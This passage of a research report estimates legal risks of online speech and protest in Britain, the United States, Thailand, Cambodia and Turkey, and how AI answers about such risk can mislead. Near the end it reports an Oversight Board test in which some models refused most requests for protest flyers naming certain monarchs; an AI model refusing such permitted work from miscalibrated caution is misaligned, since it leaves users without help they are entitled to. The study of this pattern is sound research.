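Sorting posts into political and non-political would also take judgement. AllSides, a website that compares news coverage, describes the arrest of the comedy writer Graham Linehan over posts on X about transgender people. One of the posts advised readers to punch a trans woman in a women-only space "if all else fails". One researcher might classify the arrest under political opinion and another under incitement to violence.

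### Cumbria, Northumbria and Staffordshire

Big Brother Watch calls the enforcement of these laws a "postcode lottery". Over five years, police in Cumbria made 25.7 arrests per 10,000 residents, while those in neighbouring Northumbria made 1.9. The table gives rates per 10,000 residents for the whole period.

| Police force | Arrests | Charges | Arrests per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbria | 25.7 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
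| Thames Valley | 14.1 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| National average | 10.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Merseyside | 5.4 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Northumbria | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Staffordshire | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

A model that gave everyone the national arrest rate would understate the rate in Cumbria by a factor of 2.4. It would overstate the rate by a factor of 5.6 in Northumbria and 18 in Staffordshire.

Police forces rank differently by charge rate than by arrest rate. Cumbria's arrest rate is 14 times Northumbria's, but its charge rate is less than four times as high. Staffordshire has the lowest arrest rate of any force that supplied complete data, yet its charge rate is slightly above average. This is probably because police may arrest someone only when necessary and can invite a suspect to a voluntary interview instead. Staffordshire officers seem to do this often and then bring charges. A warning based on arrests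 would make Staffordshire seem unusually safe, although people there are about as likely as people elsewhere to be charged.

Some of the variation between forces may also come from record-keeping. *The Times* gave Leicestershire the highest rate of any force for 2023, at 83 arrests per 100,000 people, or about 975 arrests. Big Brother Watch reported 1,061 arrests there over five years, which puts the force below the national average. Unless nearly all of those arrests happened in 2023, the two requests must have produced counts of different things.

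The figures for other forces have similar discrepancies. Big Brother Watch's table lists 875 arrests for Cleveland rather than 354, and the extra months it covers are unlikely to explain the gap. Northamptonshire Police reported 1,340 arrests for 2021 to 2024, so Big Brother Watch's total of 1,900 would require 560 in 2025, more than twice the number in 2024. Devon and Cornwall Police gave 170 arrests for 2022 in one reply but 314 in another, according to Dawlish Today's *Nearly 100 arrested for malicious communications already this year* (2025).

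Cumbria's high rate is more trustworthy because it appears in three counts. *The Times* found 58 arrests per 100,000 people in 2023, the *Daily Mail* found 42.5 in 2024, and Big Brother Watch's figure works out at 51 a year.

Political posts are not necessarily 14 times as risky in Cumbria as in Northumbria. Forces may differ mainly in whether they use communications offences or harassment law against abusive former partners. The local gap for political speech could then be much smaller than the table suggests, or much larger if a few forces are unusually likely to act on online arguments.

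### What an arrest without a conviction means

Campaigners regard the arrests themselves as a serious harm. Big Brother Watch argues that detention punishes even people who are never charged, because it is stressful and embarrassing, can damage their careers, and may lead to bail conditions. The man in the dispute over the dog waited two years for a court to find him not guilty. Big Brother Watch also doubts that many of the arrests were necessary, since some forces make around ten for every charge. It believes the arrests discourage other people from speaking, but that claim needs separate evidence. The Free Speech Union objects partly to police priorities. In its *More than 62,000 people have been arrested for speech offences*, the group's head, Toby Young, asks why officers are policing tweets when they could be policing the streets.

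Ministers and police put more weight on the people who receive the messages. In a November 2025 Commons debate included in Westminster Brief's *Social Media Posts*, a speaker, apparently the responding minister, defended free expression but argued that it should never override a justice system that protects people from harm. The domestic abuse cases in Cleveland show that this concern is real and suggest another reason why so few arrests lead to a conviction. According to Attenborough, the most common reason is "evidential difficulties", specifically that the victim does not support further action.

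Much of the dispute depends on why cases end without a conviction. If someone reports a threatening former partner and later withdraws the complaint, the case adds one arrest and no conviction to the totals. So does a case in which police arrest someone over a tasteless joke and prosecutors refuse to take it up. A low conviction rate therefore can't show how many of the arrests were unjustified. Publishing the reason each case ended and the relationship between sender and recipient would do far more to settle the dispute.

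Reeds Solicitors' *Offensive or Criminal?* reports that three senior police chiefs asked the government to reform the current law. One of them, Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, did not want officers to be "arbiters of Twitter".

A model can give a good warning without deciding whether campaigners or ministers are right, because someone thinking of posting wants to know how likely an arrest is and what usually follows, whether or not it would be justified. Both sides' claims about political posts require a breakdown of arrests by subject. Without one, campaigners' totals can't support the claim that such posts are dangerous. Ministers would also need to know how many people write political posts before using the domestic abuse cases to show that arrests for those posts are rare among them.

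### Two answers to the same question

Suppose someone in Britain asks a chatbot whether it is safe to post that the prime minister is incompetent and should resign. A model could give this answer:

> You could be arrested if your post is considered grossly offensive. British police make about 12,000 arrests a year under laws on offensive, threatening and false messages, and the maximum penalty is two years in prison.

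Every statement in the answer is true, but most readers would assume that the 12,000 arrests were for posts like theirs. The answer also pairs the number of arrests with the maximum sentence, although most arrests end without a conviction and courts usually impose far lighter sentences.

The same arrest figures have led to misleading comparisons between countries. Black Dot Research's *Has the UK made over 8 times the number of arrests* examines a claim that Britain arrests far more people for social media posts than Russia does. The claim compared British arrests for a broad range of online communications with Russian criminal proceedings. A model that repeated it could leave a user thinking that it is safer to criticise the government in Russia than in Britain.

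A calibrated answer would give a rough probability, explain what the arrest figures include, and describe what would change the risk:

> That post is legal, and you are very unlikely to be arrested for it. Police make about 2 arrests a year per 10,000 residents under the main laws on offensive and false messages, but these include arrests over phone calls, threats and domestic abuse. I don't know of any count for political posts alone. For someone who posts about politics, the risk is probably below 1 in 5,000 a year on average, and for ordinary criticism like yours it should be much lower. It would be higher if you threatened someone, encouraged violence or kept messaging a person who had asked you to stop. Police in some areas, such as Cumbria, make arrests under these laws much more often than police elsewhere. If they did contact you, they might invite you to a voluntary interview instead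 of arresting you, and most arrests don't lead to a conviction.

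## United States: protest arrests and the risk to non-citizens

The British figures don't include a count of the people who post about politics. For American protests, researchers record arrests and estimate crowd sizes, which makes it possible to estimate an ordinary marcher's risk. The chance of arrest is tiny at most marches but thousands of times higher at a few sites. Non-citizens also face dangers that protest counts don't cover.

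### How often protests lead to arrests

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which has counted American protests since 2017, recorded 4,770 protests against President Trump in April and May 2025. Police arrested protesters at 20 of them, or 0.42%, according to its analysis in the online magazine Waging Nonviolence (2025). The consortium recorded injuries to police at three protests, and injuries to participants or property damage at two.

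ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports that roughly 97% of American demonstrations in all of 2025 had no violence or police intervention, so about 3% had one or the other. This figure is higher partly because ACLED includes demonstrations for every cause and counts physical interventions without arrests. It also covers the clashes over immigration raids in Los Angeles that summer.

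In 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, police arrested protesters at nearly 7% of about 12,000 events, according to consortium data published by Harvard's Ash Center. That is about 16 times the share in spring 2025. A model that learned about American protest mainly from coverage of 2020 could therefore exaggerate the danger of a typical march today.

Deaths are even rarer than arrests. On 14 June 2025, the first of three nationwide "No Kings" days against Trump, between 2 and 4.8 million people joined more than 2,150 protests, according to Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025). In Salt Lake City, an armed volunteer shot at a man carrying a gun and killed a peaceful marcher. This was one death among several million people, and police did not cause it. A warning only about arrest would not cover this kind of danger. ACLED found firearms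 at more than 50 demonstrations in 2025, and about 17% of those turned violent, more than five times the rate at other demonstrations.

### One day of marches

The second No Kings day, 18 October 2025, illustrates how to estimate personal risk from crowd size. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2025) confirmed more than 1,950 demonstrations that day. Organisers put the total crowd at over 7 million. ACLED also quotes an independent estimate of 5 to 6.5 million by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris. In the final update to *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever* (2025), those figures are the median and the upper bound, so the true number could well be below 5 million.

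At least 36 arrests were publicly reported, including 14 after a protest in Los Angeles. The last row of the table shows how the result changes if nine in ten arrests went unreported and the crowd was half the median estimate.

| Crowd | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 people | Chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million (organisers) | 36 | 0.5 | 1 in 194,000 |
| 6.5 million (upper bound) | 36 | 0.6 | 1 in 181,000 |
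| 5 million (median) | 36 | 0.7 | 1 in 139,000 |
| 2.5 million (assumed) | 360 (assumed) | 14.4 | 1 in 6,900 |

If a model had put the risk of arrest that day at 1%, its estimate would have been about 1,400 times too high based on the median crowd estimate, and 69 times too high under the most pessimistic assumptions. Better data would change the exact figures but not the advice to someone going to an ordinary march.

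Marchers also faced violence that day. Drivers hit demonstrators with trucks in Minnesota and Ohio, and people assaulted demonstrators in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. ACLED reports that nobody was critically injured.

The risk of arrest at a protest can vary widely between cities. On the third No Kings day, 28 March 2026, New York police reported no protest-related arrests among tens of thousands of demonstrators, while Los Angeles police arrested 74 people for failing to disperse, according to Good Morning America (2026). ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) for April reports that a group in Los Angeles broke away from a crowd of over 100,000 and threw rocks, bottles and concrete at officers outside a federal detention centre.

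Seventy-four arrests among 100,000 people is an average risk of about 1 in 1,350. But if the breakaway group had 1,000 members and all the arrests came from it, the risk was about 7% for them and zero for everyone else. New York's count of zero arrests is still compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000, if 30,000 people marched and arrests were independent.

### Marches, blockades and immigration sites

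Protests near immigration enforcement are far more dangerous than the average protest. The table combines the November 2025 overview with ACLED's *Confrontations between ICE and protesters* (2026). ICE (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) is the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants.

| Demonstrations | Share affected | What ACLED counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-migration, nationwide | about 3% | Violence, forced dispersal or arrests |
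| Illinois during the ICE operation of autumn 2025 | over 14% | Physical police intervention |
| Los Angeles County during the 2025 ICE operation | over 20% | Physical police intervention |
| Minnesota, 6 to 22 January 2026 | just under 30% | Physical confrontations |
| ICE facility in Broadview, near Chicago, autumn 2025 | over 50% | Intervention by law enforcement |
| ICE facility in Portland, October 2025 | about 58% | Intervention by law enforcement |

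An ICE operation in the same state doesn't always make protest dangerous. Demonstrations during smaller operations in North Carolina and Louisiana stayed peaceful, with little police intervention. The figures above are shares of events, and the risk to each participant is usually lower.

Reports of one protest at Broadview are detailed enough to estimate a participant's risk of arrest. ProPublica and FRONTLINE found that about 200 people gathered near the facility on 3 October 2025, and federal agents arrested a dozen of them within minutes. That is a risk of about 6%, more than 8,000 times the risk on the No Kings day two weeks later. Three of those arrested told reporters they had been standing in a "free speech zone" set up by state officials. This was an unusually bad day, so the rate shouldn't be applied to every protest at Broadview.

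The risk of arrest also depends on what a person does at the protest. In Portland, confrontations often began when demonstrators crossed a blue line marking the edge of the property or blocked the driveway. Someone who plans to block vehicles probably faces a much higher risk than someone on the pavement across the street. The data can't show how much higher, because pro-migration demonstrators used obstructive tactics at only about 1% of their protests in 2025 and ACLED doesn't count participants or arrests.

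Civil disobedience needs a different kind of warning, because participants may break a law expecting police to arrest them. In May 2025, an interfaith group held such a protest outside an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, and two people were arrested, according to the consortium's article as reposted by Deceleration. Someone who intends to sit in a driveway until officers remove them is likely to be arrested, so a national average is irrelevant to them.

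Some people were charged even though they had not marched or blocked anything. ProPublica describes Julian Pecora Cardenas, who livestreamed a convoy of federal agents while following it by car. Agents pulled him from the car and slammed him to the pavement, giving him a concussion. Alejandro Orellana drove a truckload of water, food and face shields to a protest in Los Angeles, and agents later raided his home. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy but later dropped the charges.

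Protest data may not include the worst outcomes near enforcement operations. Immigration officers killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minnesota in January 2026. A count of deaths at marches would probably leave both out, although their deaths matter to anyone planning to observe or confront agents.

### Arrests and charges that stood

ProPublica and FRONTLINE identified more than 300 protesters and bystanders whom federal agents had arrested during immigration sweeps and accused of crimes such as assaulting or interfering with officers. In more than a third of the cases, prosecutors had already declined to bring charges, dropped them or lost at trial, often after video contradicted the agents' accounts.

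In California, courts had convicted 32 of 116 people, many after guilty pleas to misdemeanours, and 38 cases were still pending. Of the 78 finished cases, 41% ended in a conviction. In the Chicago area, prosecutors dropped charges in at least 75 of 109 cases (69%). By comparison, courts dismissed 8.2% of all federal criminal cases in 2022, although that figure excludes arrests that never led to charges.

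The most serious charges failed especially often. Ding and Rush (2026), in *As DOJ went after protesters for felony assault*, followed 102 protesters arrested in 2025 for allegedly assaulting federal officers. The Justice Department failed to win felony convictions against most of them, and all dozen cases that went to trial ended in acquittal, mistrial or dismissal. Three more were due for trial this autumn. The cases may not be typical of the country, because they came from Los Angeles, Chicago, Portland and Washington, where Trump had deployed the National Guard or tried to, according to the Associated Press (2026). But prosecutors in Minnesota also had little success. They charged about three dozen people with assault and secured only two felony indictments, MPR News (2026) reported in May.

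A blockade case near Chicago followed a similar course. Prosecutors charged six people with felony conspiracy after a protest at Broadview in September 2025, then dropped the case against two of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Drops Charges Against Chicago-Area Anti-ICE Protesters*. The other four were accused of impeding a government vehicle. *R.I.P. Chicago Protester Prosecution (2025-2026)* (Columbus, 2026) recounts that prosecutors dropped the felony charge in April 2026 and the remaining misdemeanours in May, after a judge revealed improper conduct by the prosecution.

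Officials and critics disagree about what these failures mean, and as with the British arrests, court outcomes alone can't settle the dispute. Christy Lopez, a former Justice Department attorney, called one Broadview arrest "a gross abuse of power". The US attorney in Chicago, Andrew Boutros, told ProPublica that dropping cases showed a commitment to doing the right thing, even where someone had committed a crime. The Department of Homeland Security has said the First Amendment protects peaceful assembly but not rioting.

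The risks of detention and conviction both matter to someone deciding whether to attend a protest. Nearly all of the dozen people arrested at Broadview on 3 October went home without charges after about eight hours. The only one charged, Cole Sheridan, spent three and a half days in jail before prosecutors dismissed his case. A warning about years in prison would exaggerate the usual outcome, but a reassurance based on convictions would leave out the time people spent in custody.

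### Foreign students and visa holders

A foreign student who writes an opinion article about Gaza may face detention and the loss of the right to stay in the United States, while a citizen who does so has little reason to fear arrest. The government has relied on two provisions of immigration law, according to FIRE's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation et al. v. Rubio et al*. FIRE is a free speech group that represents the plaintiffs in a case challenging both provisions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the first, which allows deportation on foreign policy grounds, against the Columbia University student Mahmoud Khalil for pro-Palestinian speech. He used the second, which allows the government to revoke a visa "at any time", against Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had co-written an opinion article.

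The ruling in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how officials chose their targets. In March 2025 a Homeland Security team began reviewing about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them, or at most about 250 people, and passed the reports to senior officials. Agents then arrested student visa holders and permanent residents, five of whom the ruling names. The government's stated grounds included attending protests, associating with pro-Palestinian groups, social media posts and opinion articles. Officials acknowledged that none of the reports on the students relied on acts of violence or material support for terrorist groups.

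These figures allow only a very rough estimate of the risk. Five arrests among 5,000 names is 0.1%. If every report had led to an arrest or a revoked visa, the share would be just under 5%. But the five arrests are examples, not a complete count. The list also probably included citizens, whom the government can't deport. If so, the risk to the non-citizens on it would be higher than either percentage.

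Someone asking a chatbot for advice usually won't know whether they are on such a list, so their risk should be estimated as a share of all non-citizens who publicly expressed similar views. Nobody appears to have counted these people. If there were 20,000 of them and between 5 and 250 were punished, the risk would be between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 80. The total number of visa revocations wouldn't narrow this range much, because the government also revokes visas for reasons unrelated to speech.

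Two federal courts have ruled against the government. In September 2025, after a nine-day trial, a court in Massachusetts found that officials had set out to chill non-citizens' speech and that their policy violated the First Amendment. On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled in the California case that both provisions were unconstitutional when used against protected speech. Wise issued a declaration to that effect but no permanent injunction against deportation proceedings, according to Duke Law's *The Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation et al. v. Marco Rubio et al*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* explains that immigration law allows only the Supreme Court to block the deportation provision by injunction.

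The ruling gives a foreign student a strong legal defence, but it may not prevent an arrest or the start of proceedings. An AI answer that mentioned only First Amendment protection would be right about the law but could still understate the danger. If the answer took account of the 2025 arrests but not the ruling, it would probably overstate the chance of eventual deportation. Estimating how much the ruling has reduced the risk requires a count of cases since August, though a fall in that count might also mean that fewer people were speaking. FIRE reports that student journalists on visas had been declining assignments.

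An ordinary protest arrest can also have more serious consequences for a non-citizen than for a citizen. Visa applicants must disclose arrests as well as convictions, so a student may have to explain a charge that prosecutors dropped within days.

### Jailed over a meme

People who face no threat of deportation can also be jailed for what they post. Police jailed a Tennessee man for 37 days over a joke. His case shows that the risk is above zero, but a single case allows only a very rough estimate. If 100,000 people posted comparable jokes and only he was jailed, the observed rate would be 1 in 100,000, but the underlying risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000.

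The case is better evidence about severity, since it shows that an arrest over a meme can mean weeks in custody rather than hours. It may also suggest that such detentions are uncommon, because jailing someone for more than a month over a joke tends to attract national attention, and there would probably be many similar reports if it happened often. A model could reasonably mention the case to someone planning a joke about a recent killing, as long as it made clear that the outcome was exceptional.

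### What a chatbot would need to ask

A single national warning about arrest risk can be wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose 999,000 people attend ordinary marches with a 1 in 139,000 risk of arrest, and 1,000 people protest outside an immigration facility with a 6% risk. Police would arrest about 7 people in the first group and 60 in the second, for an average risk of about 1 in 15,000. A warning based on that average would overstate the risk to the ordinary marchers by a factor of about 9 and understate the risk to the people at the facility by a factor of about 900.

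A better warning would depend first on whether the user is a citizen. It should treat permanent residents as non-citizens, because agents arrested them too. The topic matters more for non-citizens, given the government's focus on speech about Israel and the Palestinians. For a protest, the warning would also depend on the exact place, whether immigration agents are likely to be there, and whether the user plans to march, block a road, follow agents or stay after police order the crowd to leave. If the user doesn't want to reveal their immigration status, the model can give separate answers for citizens and non-citizens.

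Nobody appears to have published a test of the advice chatbots give people deciding whether to join an American protest. The Oversight Board's requests about the United States didn't mention the user's immigration status or the kind of protest site, so the results can't show whether either changes the models' answers. Researchers could ask the same question as a citizen and as a student on a visa, then change the location from a town square to the Broadview facility. A model that gave the same warning every time would be badly calibrated for at least some of these users.

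## Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey: laws against insulting the ruler

Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey all make it a crime to insult the head of state. Turkey charges a far larger share of its population than Thailand does. Yet when the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers, two of them wrote every flyer against Turkey's president by name and refused 19 of 20 against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

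### What the laws forbid

| Law | Who it protects | Prison term | Who usually starts a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, section 112 | King, queen, heir and regent | 3 to 15 years | Members of the public, police |
| Cambodia, Article 437 bis (2018) | King | 1 to 5 years | Prosecutors, on the king's behalf |
| Turkey, Article 299 | President | 1 to 4 years, and more for insults in the media | The president |

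Thailand's law, often called lèse-majesté, covers anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the people it protects, according to *The unsayable* (2026), a guide to the law by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH). Anyone can report an offence to the police. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (2025), a legal aid group, documented 317 cases up to August 2025, at least 168 of which began with reports from the public. In one case this year, the complainant had a personal conflict with the defendant. A Thai critic's risk therefore depends partly on who sees a post and whether they bear a grudge.

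Thai officials don't always agree on what counts as an insult. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights reports that in August 2026 a court sentenced the activist Tantawan Tuatulanon to two years over a livestream about the clearing of a farmers' protest before a royal motorcade. A month earlier, a court had dismissed a case over a poll about royal motorcades. Prosecutors also declined to indict the activist Benja Apan for a protest speech, because they judged it to be criticism of the government's performance and not of the king.

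The Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), which sends observers to trials, monitored 120 insult and defamation hearings in Turkey in 2025 and early 2026. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was the complainant in 52 of them, according to MLSA's *When a news report is deemed defamation*.

### Turkey's case counts

Turkey has enforced its insult law far more often since Erdoğan became president in 2014. Officials investigated four people under Article 299 in 2010 and 36,000 in 2019, according to Global Voices. Reading the statute alone would not have revealed the increased risk.

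The table combines Justice Ministry figures from Middle East Eye (2019) for 2018, Topuz's *264 children aged 12-14 stood trial for 'insulting' Erdoğan in six years* for 2019, Global Voices for 2020, and Medya News (2023) for 2021 and 2022. An undated Medya News article probably covers 2023. The last row comes from the Turkish Ministry of Justice's *Justice Statistics 2025* (2026).

| Year | Insults to | Investigated | Charged or tried | Convicted | Sentence or judgment deferred |
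|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | President | 26,115 | – | 2,462 | – |
| 2019 | President | 36,066 | 11,371 | – | – |
| 2020 | President | about 31,000 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | President and state | 48,069 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | President and state | – | 7,712 | 1,872 | 3,135 |
| 2023 (probably) | President and state | – | 6,879 | 1,601 | 1,982 |
| 2025 | President and state | 21,303 | 7,414 | 1,923 | 2,127 |

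The rows don't form a consistent series because some count people and others count files. The 2021 figure of 48,069 probably includes investigations from earlier years, while the 2025 figure covers only suspects in new files.

News reports have already missed that distinction. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *207 minors convicted in Turkey in 2025 for insulting Erdoğan, government* reports that the number of cases filed rose to 59,780 in 2025. In the ministry's table, 31,675 of those files were left over from earlier years and only 28,105 were new. A chatbot that gave 59,780 as the number of new cases would more than double the actual figure.

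Most Turkish investigations don't end in a charge. Of the suspects whose investigations concluded in 2025, prosecutors charged 29% and dropped the case against 45%. Most of the rest probably had their files transferred or merged with others. Courts then ruled on 6,700 defendants, convicting 29%, acquitting 28% and deferring judgment on 32%. A deferred judgment means that the judge found the defendant guilty but postponed announcing the conviction, subject to conditions.

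These laws can harm people well before any verdict. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the student Esila Ayık spent 40 days in detention after holding a banner calling Erdoğan a dictator at a protest in Istanbul. MLSA's observers also saw courts impose travel bans on defendants who were not in custody.

MLSA found that 62% of the defendants in its records worked in the media, but its observers concentrate on journalists' trials and the same people appear repeatedly. One journalist, Furkan Karabay, was a defendant in 15 of the 120 hearings. The thousands of people prosecutors charge every year must include many who aren't journalists. A model that learned about Article 299 from famous trials could therefore wrongly reassure an ordinary user.

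### Thailand's case counts

Thailand prosecutes far fewer people but can punish them much more severely. FIDH counts at least 461 people prosecuted under section 112 between May 2014 and July 2026, of whom at least 199 received prison sentences. The conviction rate was 79.6%. The longest sentence was 50 years, because courts add up the terms for separate offences. The ten longest averaged about 30 years. Some sentences are much shorter, such as the 18 months one former citizen journalist received.

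New charges under section 112 have become rare. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights counted at least 284 people charged by August 2025, 291 by February 2026 and 293 by August, an increase of only nine in a year. People may also have become more cautious. Civil society monitors counted 1,516 public assemblies in 2021 but only about 120 in 2025. FIDH attributes the decline partly to section 112, although protest movements also fade for other reasons.

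According to FIDH, Thai courts rejected about 90% of bail applications in section 112 cases from 2024 onwards. The same person can apply many times, so this figure doesn't measure the share of defendants jailed while awaiting trial. FIDH recorded 347 rejections for all defendants from 2023 to July 2026, and the human rights lawyer Arnon Nampa alone had 146 between September 2023 and March 2026. Only 12 people were in detention awaiting trial or appeal in July 2026.

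Thai protesters are more likely to be charged under other laws than under section 112. The authorities have charged or prosecuted at least 2,004 people over protests or political expression since July 2020, only about 15% of them under section 112. An amnesty law that took effect in August 2026 covers many political offences committed before mid-July 2025 but excludes section 112. A model trained before the law took effect could therefore overstate the danger from an old protest charge but still be right about the danger of insulting the king.

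### Charges per million people

Turkey had 86.1 million people at the end of 2025, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s justice ministry records 16.8 million suspect entries in 2025* (2026). The justice ministry's 2025 figures combine Article 299 with two articles on insulting the state and its symbols. MLSA gives separate figures for 2021, when Article 299 accounted for 12,443 of 13,934 decisions, or 89%. The second row below assumes the same share in 2025. The Thai rates assume a population of 66 million.

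| Country and period | People charged per year | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2025, all three articles | 7,414 | 86 |
| Turkey, 2025, Article 299 (estimate) | about 6,600 | 77 |
| Thailand, May 2014 to October 2020 | about 26 | 0.4 |
| Thailand, November 2020 to August 2025 | about 59 | 0.9 |
| Thailand, September 2025 to August 2026 | 9 | 0.1 |

By this measure, Turkey's rate is about 85 times Thailand's rate in the busiest period and over 500 times Thailand's rate in the past year. The Thai lawyers' counts are minimums, but the lawyers would have to have missed nearly 99% of cases for Thailand's rate to match Turkey's even in the busiest period. All Thai charges over protest and political expression total only about 5 per million people a year.

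The table has no row for Cambodia because there is no reliable count of cases under the law that protects its king. Prosecutors may still use that law. The Oversight Board found that Cambodia actively enforces laws against criticising authority, but that finding covers more than insults to the king. Cambodia has about 17 million people, so prosecutors would need to charge roughly 1,300 people a year to match Turkey's rate. That many prosecutions over a largely ceremonial king would probably have been noticed.

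### Refusals by named ruler

For each leader, the Board's researchers asked each model five times to write a flyer criticising that leader by name. The table gives the number of refusals for the three models the Board describes in most detail.

| Leader | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | 5 | 5 | – |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 4 | 5 | 5 |
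| Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| President Erdoğan, Turkey | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| President Lai, Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prime Minister Ishiba, Japan | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| President Boric, Chile | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| King Charles, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| President Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and Llama refused more often when asked about Thailand's king than about Erdoğan, even though Turkey brings more charges per head for insulting its ruler. If their refusals matched prosecution rates, Erdoğan would have drawn the most.

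Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five requests about Erdoğan, which seems to fit the enforcement data better. But this is weak evidence that it was responding to Article 299, because it also refused four requests about the president of Taiwan, which hardly enforces such laws.

Llama wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan even though it answered that there were no good reasons to protest against him, so the flyers aren't evidence that it would recommend protesting.

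### Severity, reputation and rules about named people

The maximum sentence is 15 years in Thailand and about four in Turkey, which could explain why Gemini and Llama were more cautious about Thailand. Sentence length can't explain their greater caution about Cambodia, where the maximum of five years is close to Turkey's. Turkey has also imposed more prison sentences per head than Thailand. Turkish courts handed down 687 under Article 299 in 2018, or about 8 per million people, while Thailand has averaged about 0.25 per million a year since 2014. Middle East Eye cautions that it was unclear how many of the Turkish defendants served their sentences.

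How well known a law is doesn't explain the pattern either. Erdoğan is much better known internationally than Sihamoni, and Article 299 has drawn years of news coverage and a 2021 judgment against Turkey from the European Court of Human Rights. A model that responded to the amount of coverage should have been more cautious about Turkey than about Cambodia.

The term "lèse-majesté" fits the pattern of refusals better. Gemini's reasoning text mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté for almost all requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Turkey's Article 299 gives a president much the same protection, but people seldom call it lèse-majesté. Gemini may have learned to associate the term with danger without learning how many people each country prosecutes. The evidence is limited, because a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its refusal, and both models also refused requests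 about China's president, Xi Jinping. Monarchy alone can't be the cause, because neither model refused any requests about King Charles.

The models' training data may also contain different amounts of criticism of each ruler. Critics of Erdoğan have published a lot in many languages, but far less English text criticizes Sihamoni. Grok 4 Fast answered all five times that people should support Sihamoni, though it supported no other authority in the restrictive countries. But a lack of critical material doesn't always lead to refusal. Llama sometimes cited a lack of information when it answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Japan's prime minister, yet it wrote every requested flyer about him.

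A rule against targeting named people could also explain some refusals. Claude sometimes cited such a rule but didn't apply it consistently. If the rule did play a part, requests about offices should have drawn fewer refusals than requests about named leaders, but the Board didn't compare the two. The rule can't fully explain Gemini's refusals, because Gemini cited lèse-majesté laws in one refusal of a request about "the King of Thailand".

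Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, though it could easily explain the small ones. If Gemini were equally likely to refuse flyers about Sihamoni and Erdoğan, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five of its refusals in ten requests were about Sihamoni. Claude refused four requests about Erdoğan and five about Vajiralongkorn, a difference that could easily arise from the same underlying rate. A model that refused none of five requests could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 50%, and repeating one request five times can't show how a model would respond to different wording.

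The refusals do not follow the rates above, which are charges per resident, but they could still be consistent with the risk per critic. Nobody appears to have counted the critics in either country, but suppose that each year one person in ten in Turkey publicly insults the president and one in 2,000 in Thailand publicly criticises the king. At Turkey's 2025 rate and Thailand's average for 2020 to 2025, the chance of a charge would be about 1 in 1,300 for the Turkish critic and 1 in 560 for the Thai one. The Thai critic would then face more than twice the risk, although Turkey charges far more people.

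Researchers could use a fictional country to separate the effect of a law's name on a model's warnings from the effect of its enforcement. They could call the same offence "lèse-majesté" in one version and "insulting the president" in another, then vary the number of prosecutions. A well-calibrated model's warnings would change only with the number of prosecutions.

### From the offence to the likely outcome

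When an AI cites an insult law in refusing a request, the offence can exist even where a charge is unlikely. If one million people publicly insulted Erdoğan in 2025, about 1 in 150 of them faced charges under Article 299, or about 1 in 1,500 if ten million did. A charge would have been more likely than not only if fewer than about 13,000 people in the country had publicly insulted him.

Thai protests provide another rough check. Between November 2020 and July 2026, speeches and advocacy at public assemblies led to 60 cases under section 112. Monitors counted about 3,900 assemblies from 2020 to 2025, so even if each case came from a different assembly, over 98% of assemblies led to no case. Many of the assemblies presumably had nothing to do with the monarchy, so the risk of giving a speech about the king was higher than this figure suggests. More than half of all section 112 cases concerned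 online expression, for which no comparable total exists.

A good warning would distinguish between Turkey and Thailand. In Turkey, someone who insults the president could realistically be investigated, but most suspects are never charged, and courts often defer judgment on those they find guilty. In Thailand, charges are now rare, but they usually lead to conviction and can bring years in prison. Multiplying the chance of a charge by the severity of the penalty would hide this difference, which matters to someone who could cope with a fine or a court hearing but not a long sentence.

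### Travellers and people abroad

Foreigners can face these laws too. In April 2025, Thai authorities charged the American academic Paul Chambers under section 112 and detained him for a day in a case related to a seminar about the monarchy and the military. They also revoked his visa and had his university dismiss him, and he left the country, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Thailand* (2026). Also in April 2025, a Turkish court convicted the Swedish journalist Kaj Joakim Medin of insulting Erdoğan for his reporting and social media posts.

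These cases don't show that an ordinary tourist faces much danger. Turkish courts convicted 2,462 people under Article 299 in 2018, of whom 12 were foreigners. Turkey receives tens of millions of foreign visitors a year, so even if all 12 were visitors, the rate would be below one conviction per million visits. Chambers worked in Thailand and Medin was a journalist, so their cases aren't a good guide to the risk for someone on holiday.

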